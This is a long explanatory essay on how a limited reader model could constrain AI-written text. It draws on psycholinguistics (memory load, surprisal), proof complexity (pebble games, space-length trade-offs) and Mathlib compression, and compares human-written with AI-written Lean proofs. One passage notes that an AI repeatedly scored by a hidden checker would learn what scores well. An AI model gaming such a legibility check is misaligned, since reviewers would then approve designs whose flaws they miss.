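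The plain versions helped both groups, so there is no expertise reversal here. Similarly, *What did I sign?* reports that people with more language experience understood contracts better but lost just as much comprehension when the contract was in legal language. Expertise probably didn't reverse the benefit because the plain versions rearranged the text and simplified its words without adding explanations that an expert would find redundant. A developer could therefore apply the same strict limit on nesting to all readers, even though no single amount of explanation suits everyone.

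The gains were modest, and people still forgot roughly half of what the plain versions said. Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* calls the study of lawyers misleading because of design flaws, though the earlier experiments with non-lawyers don't depend on that study. Recalling a contract is also a different task from checking one with the text in view.

People without legal training write this way too. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024), 280 people wrote short texts about crimes. They nested more clauses when writing a law than when writing a story about the crime or describing the law to tourists. An AI that learns to write from human text may pick up such habits, but a restricted AI would have seen no contracts to imitate.

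### Memory or expectation

Martínez and colleagues attribute the difficulty of legal language largely to limits on working memory. Another possibility is that nested clauses are difficult because they are rare, so readers don't expect them. Psychologists who study reading have developed both ideas into measures they can compare with reading times.

Edward Gibson, a co-author of the legal studies, proposed the best-known memory measure. It counts the words or positions a sentence still needs to be complete. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox, 2026) illustrates it with "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president." At "Mary", the reader is waiting for three verbs and two places where the objects of those verbs would normally go, five items in total. The same facts are much easier to read as "Mary met the senator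 who attacked the reporter who ignored the president", where at most one item is pending at any point. Gibson's theory also holds that linking words is harder when they are far apart.

The expectation-based account uses surprisal, which measures how unlikely a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | the words so far)

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences such as "The baby's face puckered when she ate something …", which people most often complete with "sour" and occasionally with "slimy". If "sour" had a probability of 1/2 and "slimy" 1/64, their surprisals would be 1 bit and 6 bits, and surprisal theory would predict six times as much difficulty for "slimy".

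Predictability could matter even to a reader who never tries to guess the next word. As *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains, Roger Levy showed that a word's surprisal equals the amount by which it changes the reader's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. Suppose four structures are equally likely, and the next word is certain under one of them and impossible under the other three. The word has a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It raises the probability of the correct structure from 1/4 to 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of such a change, is also 2 bits.

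Surprisal generally predicts reading times well. Its main problem is with garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they later have to abandon, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell." (The horse that someone raced past the barn fell.) According to *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026), surprisal underestimates how difficult these sentences are, perhaps because it doesn't separate revising the sentence's grammatical structure from other kinds of surprise. But *An Existence Proof* presents language models whose surprisal can explain the effect, so the theory's success depends partly on where the probabilities come from.

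Memory measures have a different weakness, in that some predict reading times poorly for natural text. Laboratory experiments show that linking distant words takes extra effort, but *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021) notes that Demberg and Keller found no such effect when people read natural text. Kajikawa and colleagues tested the effect of holding earlier words in memory, using five sets of reading times for stories and articles. They measured how much information, in bits, the earlier words carry about the words still to come. Adding this measure to surprisal, word length and word frequency improved the predictions in all five sets. Gibson's simpler count of pending words, added by itself, gave a significant improvement in only two, and people read slightly faster where more words were pending.

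That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the simple count, though perhaps less of one than it seems. Ordinary stories rarely come near the limit, and a cap on pending words only has to rule out the extreme cases, where memory theories work best. The measure that performed better also relies on far more human data than a count does, because Kajikawa and colleagues calculated it with BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of human text.

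When clauses are very deeply nested, readers may not notice that part of the sentence is missing. Many English speakers accept sentences like "The reporter who the senator who Mary met ignored the president", which lacks a verb saying what the senator did. *The Missing VP Illusion in Spanish* found that Spanish speakers accepted such ungrammatical sentences more often than the correct versions. Under a memory-based explanation, readers forget one of the verbs they were waiting for. But the illusion was weaker when Spanish word order put fewer verbs in a row, which fits the expectation-based view that long runs of verbs cause trouble because they are rare. Under either explanation, limiting nesting would remove one kind of sentence in which readers overlook errors.

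The two accounts require giving a restricted AI very different amounts of information about people. A program needs only a grammar and a number to enforce a limit on pending items. In a formal language, the grammar is already explicit, and the program could count open brackets. English grammar contains more information about people, but far less than the statistics of everything they write.

To estimate how predictable "slimy" is after "ate something", a system has to know what people eat, what makes babies pull faces and how people usually talk about it. That knowledge is a large part of a rich human model, and it still wouldn't give the developer one correct set of probabilities. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three language models with human guesses for 3,085 sentences. The best correlation was 0.45, agreement was worse for less likely words, and the models reached their predictions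 in different ways. More powerful models don't solve this problem. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that large language models now predict words much better than people do, partly because they remember the preceding text better, and recommends building models with more human-like memory. So a developer who gave the AI a full language model would probably still have to add a memory limit.

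A separate program could contain the language model and return only a score for each draft. But over many drafts, the AI would learn what scores well, much as repeated debugging gradually favours designs whose flaws the engineers miss.

Without such statistics, the AI would have no way to catch garden-path sentences. "The horse raced past the barn fell" has seven familiar words and requires readers to hold very little in memory at any point. It would pass a memory limit and a check against the concept library, but most readers would still misread it the first time.

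## Formal models of a reader with few parameters

Every expression in a formal language has exactly one reading, so formal languages have no garden-path sentences. Computer scientists and mathematicians have used such languages, or simple arithmetic, to define how much a person must remember during a calculation or a proof. Their definitions show how a memory limit could be written down, and some come with theorems about the trade-offs of imposing one. The definitions have little experimental support, though, and most describe someone working without paper.

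### A person as a computer with two memories

Blum and Vempala (2017), in *The Complexity of Human Computation*, describe a person as a computer with two memories. Long-term memory is practically unlimited and quick to read, but slow to write. Short-term memory is quick to read and write, but holds only two or three chunks. A chunk is a pointer, the address of some item in memory, such as a digit, a word or a piece of music. Blum and Vempala point out that psychologists have no definition this exact. Blum and Vempala chose a limit of two or three because they found that people could not use more during a calculation. They speculate that the rest of the seven chunks usually cited for short-term memory are used for other things.

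The model was designed for passwords. A person memorises a rule and a secret key once, and can then turn the name of any website into a password without writing anything down. The model measures the effort of these two stages separately. Preparation effort is mainly the number of chunks the person must store in long-term memory. The alphabet takes 26 chunks as a list, and a table that pairs each letter with a digit takes 52. Processing effort is the number of reads and writes. Looking up a memorised pair counts as 1, and so does moving a pointer one place along. Adding two digits counts as 1 for each digit of the answer, so 4 + 3 counts as 1 and 4 + 9 counts as 2.

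One of their schemes produces a digit by adding up the secret values of the letters in the website's name and keeping only the last digit of the total. Suppose that A is 1, B is 2 and so on, starting again from 0 at J. (A real key would be random.) For GMAIL, the calculation goes like this:

| Letter | Value | Running total | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 7 | 7 | 3 (look up, store, move on) |
| M | 3 | 0, from 10 | 4 (look up, add for 2, move on) |
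| A | 1 | 1 | 3 (look up, add for 1, move on) |
| I | 9 | 0, from 10 | 4 |
| L | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Giving the answer, 2, takes one more step, so the total is 18. Blum and Vempala estimate half a second to a second per step, which makes 9 to 18 seconds. The person holds three chunks throughout: their place in the name, the value of the current letter and the running total. (The formula in the paper gives 14 steps, because it leaves out four of the moves to the next letter.)

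Complexity theory usually asks how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger, and ignores constant factors. Blum and Vempala reject this approach for people, whose inputs are short and whose brains do not get faster every year. A method that takes 10^(x/10) steps eventually needs far more than one that takes 10(x + 10), but it needs fewer for every input up to x = 25, where the two take about 316 and 350 steps. Similarly, most people would check whether 91 is prime by trying divisors, although this is far slower than other methods for very large numbers.

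They also observe that someone may be able to carry out each of two procedures but not one after the other, because the intermediate result is too large to remember. The same could happen with proofs, so a theorem proved from two readable lemmas may not itself be readable.

The two costs correspond roughly to parts of a reader model with few parameters. Preparation cost covers the concept library, and processing cost covers memory and step length. In Blum and Vempala's model, people cannot write to long-term memory during processing, so a new name counts as one of the two or three items that short-term memory can hold, even if the text defined it two lines ago. Preparation cost is a cruder measure. The Gettysburg Address has a preparation cost of 272, the same as any 272 random words, although Blum and Vempala acknowledge that meaning greatly helps memorisation. A developer could hardly use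 this measure to predict how hard a mathematical definition is to learn.

Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2018), in *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, tested two simpler schemes on people recruited online. In both, the person replaces each letter of the website's name with a secret consonant and then adds a fixed string of three characters. One group memorised the consonants for 20 letters. The other group memorised three words, such as "adjust flight computer", and replaced each letter with the next consonant in those words, so that "a" became "d" and "m" became "p".

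An eight-character password takes 18 steps in either scheme under the model's rules (the printed total is 17, which misses one of the listed steps). Participants took about 19 seconds with the memorised consonants and 25 seconds with the three words, so an estimate of one second per step was about right for the consonants but too low for the words. This is probably because the model counts replacing a letter as a single step, which is realistic only after a lot of practice. Until then, people have to search through their three words. Smith's students had the same problem with renamed groups of binary digits.

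Many participants did not keep it up. Of the 66 people who started, 26 completed the month of tests, and most of those still used a button that reminded them of their key at least once in the last test. Samadi and colleagues did not vary the number of chunks, so their study provides no evidence for the limit of two or three. (Ai and colleagues have tested a related measure, the cognitive cost of applying a rule that a computer has learned.)

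### The width of a proof

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar count for proofs. He wanted something more precise than words such as "elegant" or "transparent", and thought memory was a good place to look for it. *The Width of a Proof* (Hanna, 2014) distinguishes a proof's length, the number of steps it takes, from its width, the number of distinct things someone has to keep in mind at once.

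Gowers's example is multiplying 47 by 52 in one's head. The school method is to work out 47 × 2 = 94, then 47 × 5, and then add the two results with the right number of zeros. The busiest moment comes just after 7 × 5 = 35, when the person has to remember five items: 94, the 4 and the 5 that they still have to multiply, the 5 they have just obtained and the 3 they are carrying. Alternatively, they may notice that 47 × 52 is 47 less than 47 × 53, which is (50 − 3)(50 + 3):

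47 × 52 = 50² − 3² − 47 = 2500 − 9 − 47 = 2444

Now they need to remember at most three items: 2500, 9 and 47.

Hanna explains the saving in terms of digits, but both methods require six digits at their busiest moment. The short method reaches six when the person has 2491 and still has to subtract 47. The short method is better only if a number such as 2500 counts as one item. It probably does for most adults, but this depends on the person doing the calculation.

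Hanna similarly objects that width counts digits, concepts and rules alike, although a fairly sophisticated idea may well take up more mental capacity than a few digits. The short method also relies on the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², which the person must already know. Hanna suggests giving different weights to different types of information, and perhaps counting how long someone has to remember each item. People can forget the interim digits as soon as they have the answer, but they need to know the identity permanently.

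In a reader model with few parameters, the identity would be part of the concept library, and using it would add no load. That is a reasonable way to count, but it makes a limit on width depend on the library, as a limit on chunks does.

Low width does not guarantee that a proof makes sense to people either. Hanna discusses Gowers's proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms. Since √2 also equals (2 − √2)/(√2 − 1), substituting p/q for √2 gives p/q = (2q − p)/(p − q). The new fraction has a smaller numerator and denominator, which contradicts the assumption. A reader has to remember only one strange expression and can easily verify the rest, but may have no idea why anyone would think of that expression. An AI that searched for proofs of low width might well produce many such tricks.

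Gowers focused mainly on what makes a proof memorable, and hoped that a good theory of this would more or less explain understanding. Hanna suspects that he overstates how firmly research has established the link between memorability and understanding. A reviewer checking a design has to follow it only during the review and doesn't need to remember it afterwards. Gowers also conceded that width has no formal definition yet. In a 2018 blog post quoted in Learning Subwiki's *Memorization in mathematics*, he suggested that our limited short-term memory largely explains which mathematical statements we find interesting.

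### Proofs on a blackboard

Proof complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how long or large proofs have to be, defines a proof's length and space more exactly. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (Nordström, 2013) describes someone presenting a proof on a blackboard. At each step, they may copy a starting assumption onto the board, erase a line, or write a new line that follows from the lines currently on the board. The proof's length is the total number of lines they write, including repeats. Its space is the largest number of lines on the board at any one time.

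A developer could turn this into a written specification for a restricted AI:

- The AI may write any statement from the concept library on the board at any time.
- Every other new line must follow from lines on the board by one permitted rule.
- The AI may erase a line at any time, and may derive it again later.
- The board never contains more than s lines.
- The AI writes no more than N lines in total.

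A program can check all of this by counting, as long as the AI marks what it erases and when. Finding the smallest workable s is much harder. Nordström reports that it is PSPACE-complete even for a restricted type of proof, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient general method exists. But the checker can work without the smallest s, because it only needs a proof that stays within the limit.

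To study how much space a proof needs, researchers draw it as a diagram, with arrows from each line to the lines that depend on it, and play a pebble game on the diagram. A pebble on a line means that the line is on the board. The player may remove any pebble at any time, but may place one on a line only if every line it directly depends on has a pebble, so starting assumptions are always available. The player tries to place a pebble on the conclusion while using as few pebbles as possible at once.

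Suppose a proof starts from four facts: a, b, c and d. It derives e from a and b, derives f from c and d, and then derives the conclusion g from e and f. The diagram is a complete binary tree of height 2, because the facts are two steps away from the conclusion. The player can proceed as follows:

1. Place pebbles on a, b and then e, which makes three.
2. Remove the pebbles from a and b, which leaves one.
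3. Place pebbles on c, d and then f, which makes four.
4. Remove the pebbles from c and d, and place one on g.

So the minimum is four pebbles. Nordström and Håstad (2008), in *Towards an Optimal Separation of Space and Length in Resolution*, give the general result that a complete binary tree of height h ≥ 1 needs h + 2 pebbles. A tree of height 1 needs three, one for each of the two facts and one for the conclusion. Each further level adds one, because the player has to leave a pebble on the finished half of the tree while working on the other.

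A reader with room for four lines could therefore combine four facts in pairs without looking back, but not eight. Combining 64 facts in this way takes six levels and eight pebbles. If each step may combine four facts instead of two, there are only three levels, but by the same reasoning the player needs 11 pebbles: five for the lowest level and three more for each of the others. Bigger steps make the argument shorter, but they also increase the number of lines the reader must hold at once. A limit on how many items one step may involve is therefore different from a limit on how many items are waiting, and a developer would have to specify both. (The six-line proof about four consecutive numbers needs three pebbles, or four if the reader has to remember what m stands for until the end.)

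A more general version of the game also has white pebbles, which represent guesses the player must justify later. The player may place a white pebble on any empty line, but may remove it only when every line that the guessed line directly depends on has a pebble. With both colours, a tree of height h needs h/2 + 3 pebbles, rounded down, so 64 facts require six instead of eight. This suggests that readers benefit when an author states some results first and proves them later, as mathematicians often do with lemmas.

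### How much memory a proof can need

Trees need only one more pebble when the number of facts doubles. The number of pebbles can grow much faster when a proof repeatedly uses the same results. Most of what researchers know about this concerns resolution, a simple proof system in which every line is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Its main rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". A refutation is a resolution proof that a given set of lines, called a formula, contradicts itself.

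If a formula has a refutation of length L, it also has one that uses space of at most order L/log L, though that one may derive some lines many times. Nordström reports that this bound is essentially the best possible, because some formulas have refutations of length L but need space of order L/log L in every refutation, however long. For a million lines, L/log₂ L is about 50,000, though the theorem's constant factor is unspecified. So no fixed memory limit is high enough for every argument, and an AI cannot always get around the limit by writing a longer proof in smaller pieces.

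Other arguments fit in a small memory but become much longer. *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity* (Ben-Sasson and Nordström, 2010) constructs formulas of size n that can be refuted in constant space. Their shortest refutation in space s has a length of order (n/s)², for any s up to about √n. If we ignore the constants and take n = 10,000, a refutation that uses 100 lines of memory has about 10,000 lines, while one that uses four has about 6 million. Halving the memory makes the proof four times as long, because the author has to keep rederiving erased lines.

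Their most extreme formulas have a refutation whose length and space are both proportional to n. They also have refutations that use less space, of order n/log n, but these are exponentially long. Under a fixed limit, the shortest proof that fits cannot be exponentially long, at least if the limit covers every symbol on the board. That proof never returns to an earlier state of the board, so its length is at most the number of possible boards, which grows only as a power of n when the number of symbols is fixed. With a limit of four items, a developer should probably worry more about arguments that do not fit at all than about exponential length. Growth like (n/s)² would also be a problem, since a proof of 6 million lines is too long to read.

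Allowing longer steps does not help here. The lower bounds of Ben-Sasson and Nordström hold even for a reader who immediately sees every consequence of the lines on the board, provided that each line is still a list of alternatives.

### What one line may contain

So far, every line has counted as one item. The author can exploit this, even for the tree of 64 facts, by assuming that the conclusion is false and working backwards. The first line is "g is false", the next is "e is false or f is false", and so on. Whenever the author reaches a fact, they cross it off. The board never contains more than a few lines, whatever the size of the tree. However, the list of alternatives within a line grows to seven items for the 64 facts, so the reader still has nearly as much to remember as in the game with eight pebbles.

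Nordström describes a general result of this kind by Eli Ben-Sasson. Some formulas have refutations with a constant number of lines on the board and others in which every line has constant size, but no refutation has both properties. In any refutation of these formulas, the number of lines on the board times the size of the longest line is at least of order n/log n. A limit on the number of lines therefore has to come with a limit on what each line may contain.

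Limiting the size of lines can also make refutations much longer. *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) mentions an example for refutations in which the writer has to derive a line again each time they use it. For some formulas, the length of such a refutation becomes doubly exponential in the number of variables if all its lines are short. Without that limit, a single exponential is always enough.

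In more expressive systems, the number of lines can become almost meaningless as a memory limit. Cutting planes is a system whose lines are inequalities, such as x + y − z ≥ 0, between variables that are either 0 or 1. *The space complexity of cutting planes refutations* (Galesi, Pudlák and Thapen, 2014) proved that five lines of memory are enough to refute any contradictory set of such inequalities. Five is within Cowan's range of three to five chunks, but a limit of five lines would not make any of these sets impossible to refute.

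Their method is useless to a human reader. It treats the values of the n variables as the digits of a binary number X and goes through all 2ⁿ possibilities in order. One line on the board, of the form X ≥ a, works as a counter and means that every possibility below a has failed. The proof then rules out a, replaces the line with X ≥ a + 1 and continues until no possibilities are left. With 20 variables, the proof goes through over a million cases, and the counter has coefficients as large as 524,288. *The Size of Coefficients in Cutting Planes Proofs* points out that both the coefficients and the length grow exponentially. A patient reader could verify every step without learning why the inequalities contradict each other.

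The specification's limit of N lines would exclude most such proofs, and limiting the size of coefficients would also help. Galesi and colleagues showed that if coefficients cannot exceed a fixed value, no fixed number of lines is enough for every contradiction.

### Readers with paper

The blackboard model assumes that people lose any line they erase, but the earlier lines of a printed proof stay on the page. If looking back took no effort, memory would hardly matter in resolution. Each step uses two lines to produce a third, so a limit of three lines would allow every proof. Actual readers are between these extremes, since they can look back but have to find the right line and reread it.

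In the earlier example of 64 facts combined in pairs, a reader who can hold four lines in mind can work through four facts at a time and write 16 results on the page. They can then combine these results four at a time, which gives four more, and finally combine those. Apart from reading the facts, they have to look back at most 16 + 4 = 20 times. Someone who could hold eight lines would not have to look back at all. Paper lets a reader with a small memory follow an argument that would otherwise be impossible for them, although doing so is slower and more tiring. A specification could therefore limit how often and how far readers must look back, instead of rejecting the argument outright.

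Blum and Vempala briefly suggest extending their model to a person who has a pencil but no eraser and can reread what they have written. But a single step that requires a reader to relate five variables at once, as in the experiment by Halford and colleagues, will be too difficult even with all five on the page.

The theorems also concern formulas that grow without limit, and the constants they leave out could easily matter more than anything else in a 50-line proof. This is why Blum and Vempala insist on counting steps. The result for trees is exact, and a program can count the space of any particular proof exactly, but an expression such as L/log L is of very little help to a developer deciding whether s should be four or five.

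The formulas with the worst behaviour are artificial. Researchers built them from pebble games to behave this way, and in 2013 Nordström knew of no others that have short refutations with short lines but need a lot of space. Ben-Sasson and Nordström also caution that the link between these bounds and the memory that programs use is still unclear. Arguments that need so much space may be rare in mathematics and engineering. If they are, a fixed limit would seldom do as much harm as the theorems allow.

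Resolution is also a poor model of human reasoning. The pigeonhole principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Almost everyone finds this obvious, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of it grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, because a list of alternatives cannot express how many pigeons there are. Inequalities can, so cutting planes has short proofs of the principle, and Galesi and colleagues found one that needs only five lines of memory and no coefficient above 2. Mathematicians can also define new concepts, which can make a proof much shorter, but resolution has no rule for doing this.

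## The concept library, measured in mathematics

Number notation shows how much a few definitions can shorten a text. Writing 347 with strokes alone takes 347 strokes. Adding one symbol for ten and another for a hundred reduces this to 14 symbols: three hundreds, four tens and seven ones. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) treats mathematics as a much larger case of this, in which every definition, lemma or theorem is a short name for a longer text. It also measures how much these names shorten the contents of Mathlib, which is fairly direct evidence of what a concept library does.

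### How names shorten a text

A number up to r has at most log₁₀ r + 1 digits, and each digit takes at most nine symbols. So with a symbol for each power of ten,

symbols needed ≤ 9(log₁₀ r + 1)

Writing any number up to 18 takes at most nine symbols. Any number up to 198 takes at most 18, and any number up to 1,998 takes at most 27. Each new power of ten extends the range about tenfold and requires at most nine more symbols. Aksenov and colleagues prove this more generally, for any base and for several kinds of stroke at once.

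A bigger library can make texts shorter still. Every whole number is the sum of at most four squares, so someone with a symbol for every square can write any number in four symbols or fewer. But to write the numbers up to a million this way, they would have to learn 999 new symbols. Using powers of ten instead requires only six new symbols, but a number can then take as many as 54 symbols to write. The developer of a thin reader model faces a similar choice between a long list of concepts and long explanations, so it makes little sense to choose the library and the step length separately.

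Names are much less useful when a text has no pattern. There are over a million strings of 20 letters that contain only a and b, and most have no long stretch that occurs often enough to be worth naming. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names grows only polynomially with their length, some strings will shrink by no more than a constant factor. They argue that much of formal mathematics is like this, and that human mathematics is the small part that definitions can shorten. A restricted AI that searched for proofs without favoring this part could reach results that no concept library would make short.

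Lemmas also save space, because a proof can use a lemma many times after proving it once. If each of 31 lemmas uses the one before it twice, writing out the last one in full takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, copies of the first. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed that one can always remove the lemmas from a proof in standard logic. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes how much longer this can make the proof. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov found that in the worst case the new proof is larger than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. George Boolos gave an example of a proof that takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

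Few real proofs are like this. Aryal found that only about 2% of the proofs in Mathlib could shrink by half if the repeated pieces inside each proof were named. Most of the saving comes from definitions and theorems that many proofs share.

### Mathlib written out in full

Aksenov and colleagues analysed a version of Mathlib from October 2025 with about 460,000 elements, mostly definitions, lemmas and theorems. They measured three things for each element:

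- Its wrapped length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its source text, including the proof if there is one.
- Its unwrapped length is the number of primitive terms left after replacing every name with what it stands for, again and again, until only Lean's basic vocabulary remains.
- Its depth is the largest number of such replacements in a row.

An element's unwrapped length is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of the names it mentions, counting each name as many times as it appears. For example, an element that mentions one name of unwrapped length 10 twice and another of unwrapped length 5 three times has an unwrapped length of 35. If every element mentioned the one below it twice, unwrapped length would double at each level and reach about 10⁹⁰ after 300 levels.

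Mathlib behaves much like this. Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, and the deepest elements are about 300 levels from the bottom. The longest element, a result in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. But the median wrapped length is roughly 50 to 120 tokens at almost every depth, so a typical advanced theorem takes about as much text as a typical elementary one. One entry about vector bundles has seven tokens and unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ terms.

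These totals include the proof of every result that an element relies on. A reader who accepts a theorem needs only its statement, so the saving for that reader is far smaller than 10¹⁰⁴.

The wrapped length stays constant, as if Mathlib's contributors had kept to an unstated limit on step length. When an argument grew too long for one entry, they named part of it and carried on from there. People also do this in the laboratory. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from a few basic shapes and operations. Participants could save any pattern they had made as a "helper" to reuse. Their solutions averaged about four steps per pattern throughout the series. Without helpers, the later patterns would have required many more steps than the early ones. But the researchers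 had designed the later patterns to contain parts of earlier ones, so anyone who saved the right helpers could keep their solutions short.

There are other explanations for the Mathlib result. A power of ten is always ten copies of the previous power, so its definition never gets longer, whether or not anyone has to read it. Any library that similarly builds each level from the one below will have a constant wrapped length. Aksenov and colleagues find the result unsurprising because they expect people to break up definitions that become too long. Mathlib's reviewers also shorten proofs before accepting them, probably in part to make the library easier to maintain.

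Many Lean proofs use tactics, commands that make the software work out part of the proof. Aksenov and colleagues count a tactic as one token even if it generates hundreds of internal steps. They chose this measure because counting the internal references made some proofs look long only because of the automation. For a reader following the argument, though, a single tactic may be a very large step. The finding is therefore good evidence that contributors keep their entries short, but weaker evidence that they keep the steps small. Developers can't get a step length from it either, because the 50 to 120 tokens make up a whole definition or proof, which may have many steps.

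### How AI-written proofs use names

To investigate whether AI systems use names as economically as people do, Aryal compared Mathlib with 96 projects chosen at random from OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics, and with two research projects written by people and some smaller AI-written collections. Lean converts every proof into a tree, and the proof's size is the number of nodes in the tree.

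The study looked mainly at intermediate claims, which an author proves inside a proof and then uses there. Naming a claim takes up a little space, so it pays only if the proof uses the claim often enough. By Aryal's count, a claim with a proof of size p that is needed u times saves space when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

A claim with a ten-node proof is worth naming if it is needed twice, since 10 is above the threshold of 3. Naming a claim that is needed only once never saves space.

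Realised compression measures how much of the possible saving an author achieved. Aryal first removes all the intermediate claims, which gives a size S. A is the size after putting back only those of the author's claims that save space. G is the size if a program names every repeated piece that is worth naming, including those the author overlooked. Then, adding up over all proofs,

realised share = total of log₂(S/A) ÷ total of log₂(S/G)

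Suppose a proof has 1,000 nodes without claims, 900 with the author's useful claims and 800 with the program's. The two logarithms are about 0.15 and 0.32, so the author has realised 47% of the available compression. The results were:

| Collection | Realised share, all proofs | Realised share, no automation | Proofs that are larger with their claims than without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
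| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (AI-written) | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The second column is the fairer comparison because it leaves out proofs that use certain automated tactics. These tactics write long, repetitive certificates into the proof, and an author can't name the repeated pieces inside them. OpenAI's proofs use such tactics about five times as often as Mathlib's. Without these proofs, the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib narrows from 42 percentage points to 31, which is still large.

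Aryal also reports several first impressions that did not hold up. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation. They also seemed to contain slightly more compression among their own claims, but this difference disappeared without automation. After 67 projects, OpenAI's separate lemmas appeared to shorten its projects more than Mathlib's did, but with 94 projects the difference was no longer significant. OpenAI's proofs leave more assumptions unused than Mathlib's, but the human research projects do too, so this may be normal in unpolished work. Under a statistical model trained on Mathlib, OpenAI's proofs at first looked no less predictable than Mathlib's. They were less predictable once Aryal excluded proofs with wasteful claims, which are repetitive and had masked the difference.

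The extra intermediate claims did hold up. Almost all of the waste comes from claims that a proof uses exactly once. Removing them would make the proof smaller, but a reader may still find them helpful. In the six-line proof about four consecutive numbers, for example, lines 2 and 3 are each used only once. A system that tried to maximise compression would remove them and leave the reader with a bigger step. A low realised share is therefore not the same as poor legibility, and training an AI only to write compact proofs could easily make them harder to follow.

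The measure also counts only exact repetition. Mathematicians often state a lemma in general form and then apply it to several different cases, and Aryal's method doesn't count that kind of reuse. The human research projects also come from only two efforts. Still, the results suggest that a model trained on a great deal of human writing doesn't automatically divide up its arguments as people do.

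### The Riemann proof, before and after

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is extremely long. According to the online map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it came in 175,187 files, and all but the main one are used by at least one other file, so there were no obviously unused files to delete. But on 25 November 2026, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this compact edition passed every check.

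The new version is more than 200 times shorter, so nearly all of the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the theorem. Even at an optimistic one minute per line, someone working 40 hours a week would need about 136 years to understand the original and seven months for the compact edition. Sernau also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. The people who wrote it evidently thought that a readable proof should be about four times as long as the shortest one they had.

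Mathematicians and other commentators had been blunt about how little the original proof explained. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expected distilling the ideas to take years. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Terence Tao placed it at the far end of a range from proofs written for people to proofs that exist only in Lean. Even the Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the proof, said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. These comments predate the shorter version, whose 76,000 lines of Lean don't explain the ideas either.

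Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, from 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the original Riemann hypothesis, not the generalised one. It reduces the central inequality of the proof to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them.

Much shorter summaries exist. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and condenses it to three main statements. But its account of the first statement mentions theta lifts and Galois representations attached to automorphic forms. A specialist in that area may get a good idea of the strategy, but most other mathematicians probably won't. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, said that the proof draws on most of the number theory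 of the last 50 years. If so, even a very well-written version will require a large concept library, and the only way to reduce it is to explain the missing concepts, which makes the text longer again.

### Which names to put on the list

A concept library is easy to hand over, since it is only a list. Choosing the list is harder, because many lists shorten a text equally well. For writing numbers, powers of nine would be slightly better than powers of ten, but almost nobody could read the result. There are six powers of each up to a million, and no number in that range would take more than 48 symbols with powers of nine, compared with 54 with powers of ten.

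The same is true of more advanced concepts. A matroid is a structure that generalises linear independence. Mathematicians can define it by its independent sets or by its bases, which are the largest independent sets, and either definition determines the other. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, explain that the Mathlib definition includes both because this is easier to work with. They say people choose definitions by trial and error, trying to prove standard theorems with each candidate and discarding the awkward ones.

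Some of those choices suit Lean better than they suit readers. Mathlib, for example, defines the inverse of 0 as 0, so that division always has a result. An AI that used Mathlib as its concept library could write 1/x where x may be 0. Lean would accept the expression, but most readers would assume that x is not 0 and might misunderstand the theorem. A concept library for readers needs familiar names with the meanings readers expect.

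There is probably no fast method that would always let an AI find the most useful names for the list by itself. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding even the single best helper for a set of tasks is NP-complete in a very simplified setting. Aksenov and colleagues tried keeping only the definitions in Mathlib as names, but found that these alone provided little compression. They regard identifying the right set of names as a deep open problem.

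People don't seem to choose names simply by compressing what they have already seen, either. In the second experiment by Hernandez Cano and colleagues, every group of four patterns shared a hidden part. The participants' most common helpers shortened the whole series, including patterns still to come, more than helpers chosen by a program that compressed past solutions or by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. The researchers conclude that people choose names they expect to need later. They did not build a model of this, so the conclusion rests mainly on ruling out the alternatives. The comparison also pooled the most common helpers across participants, whose individual libraries were rather different even though they had all solved the same series of puzzles.

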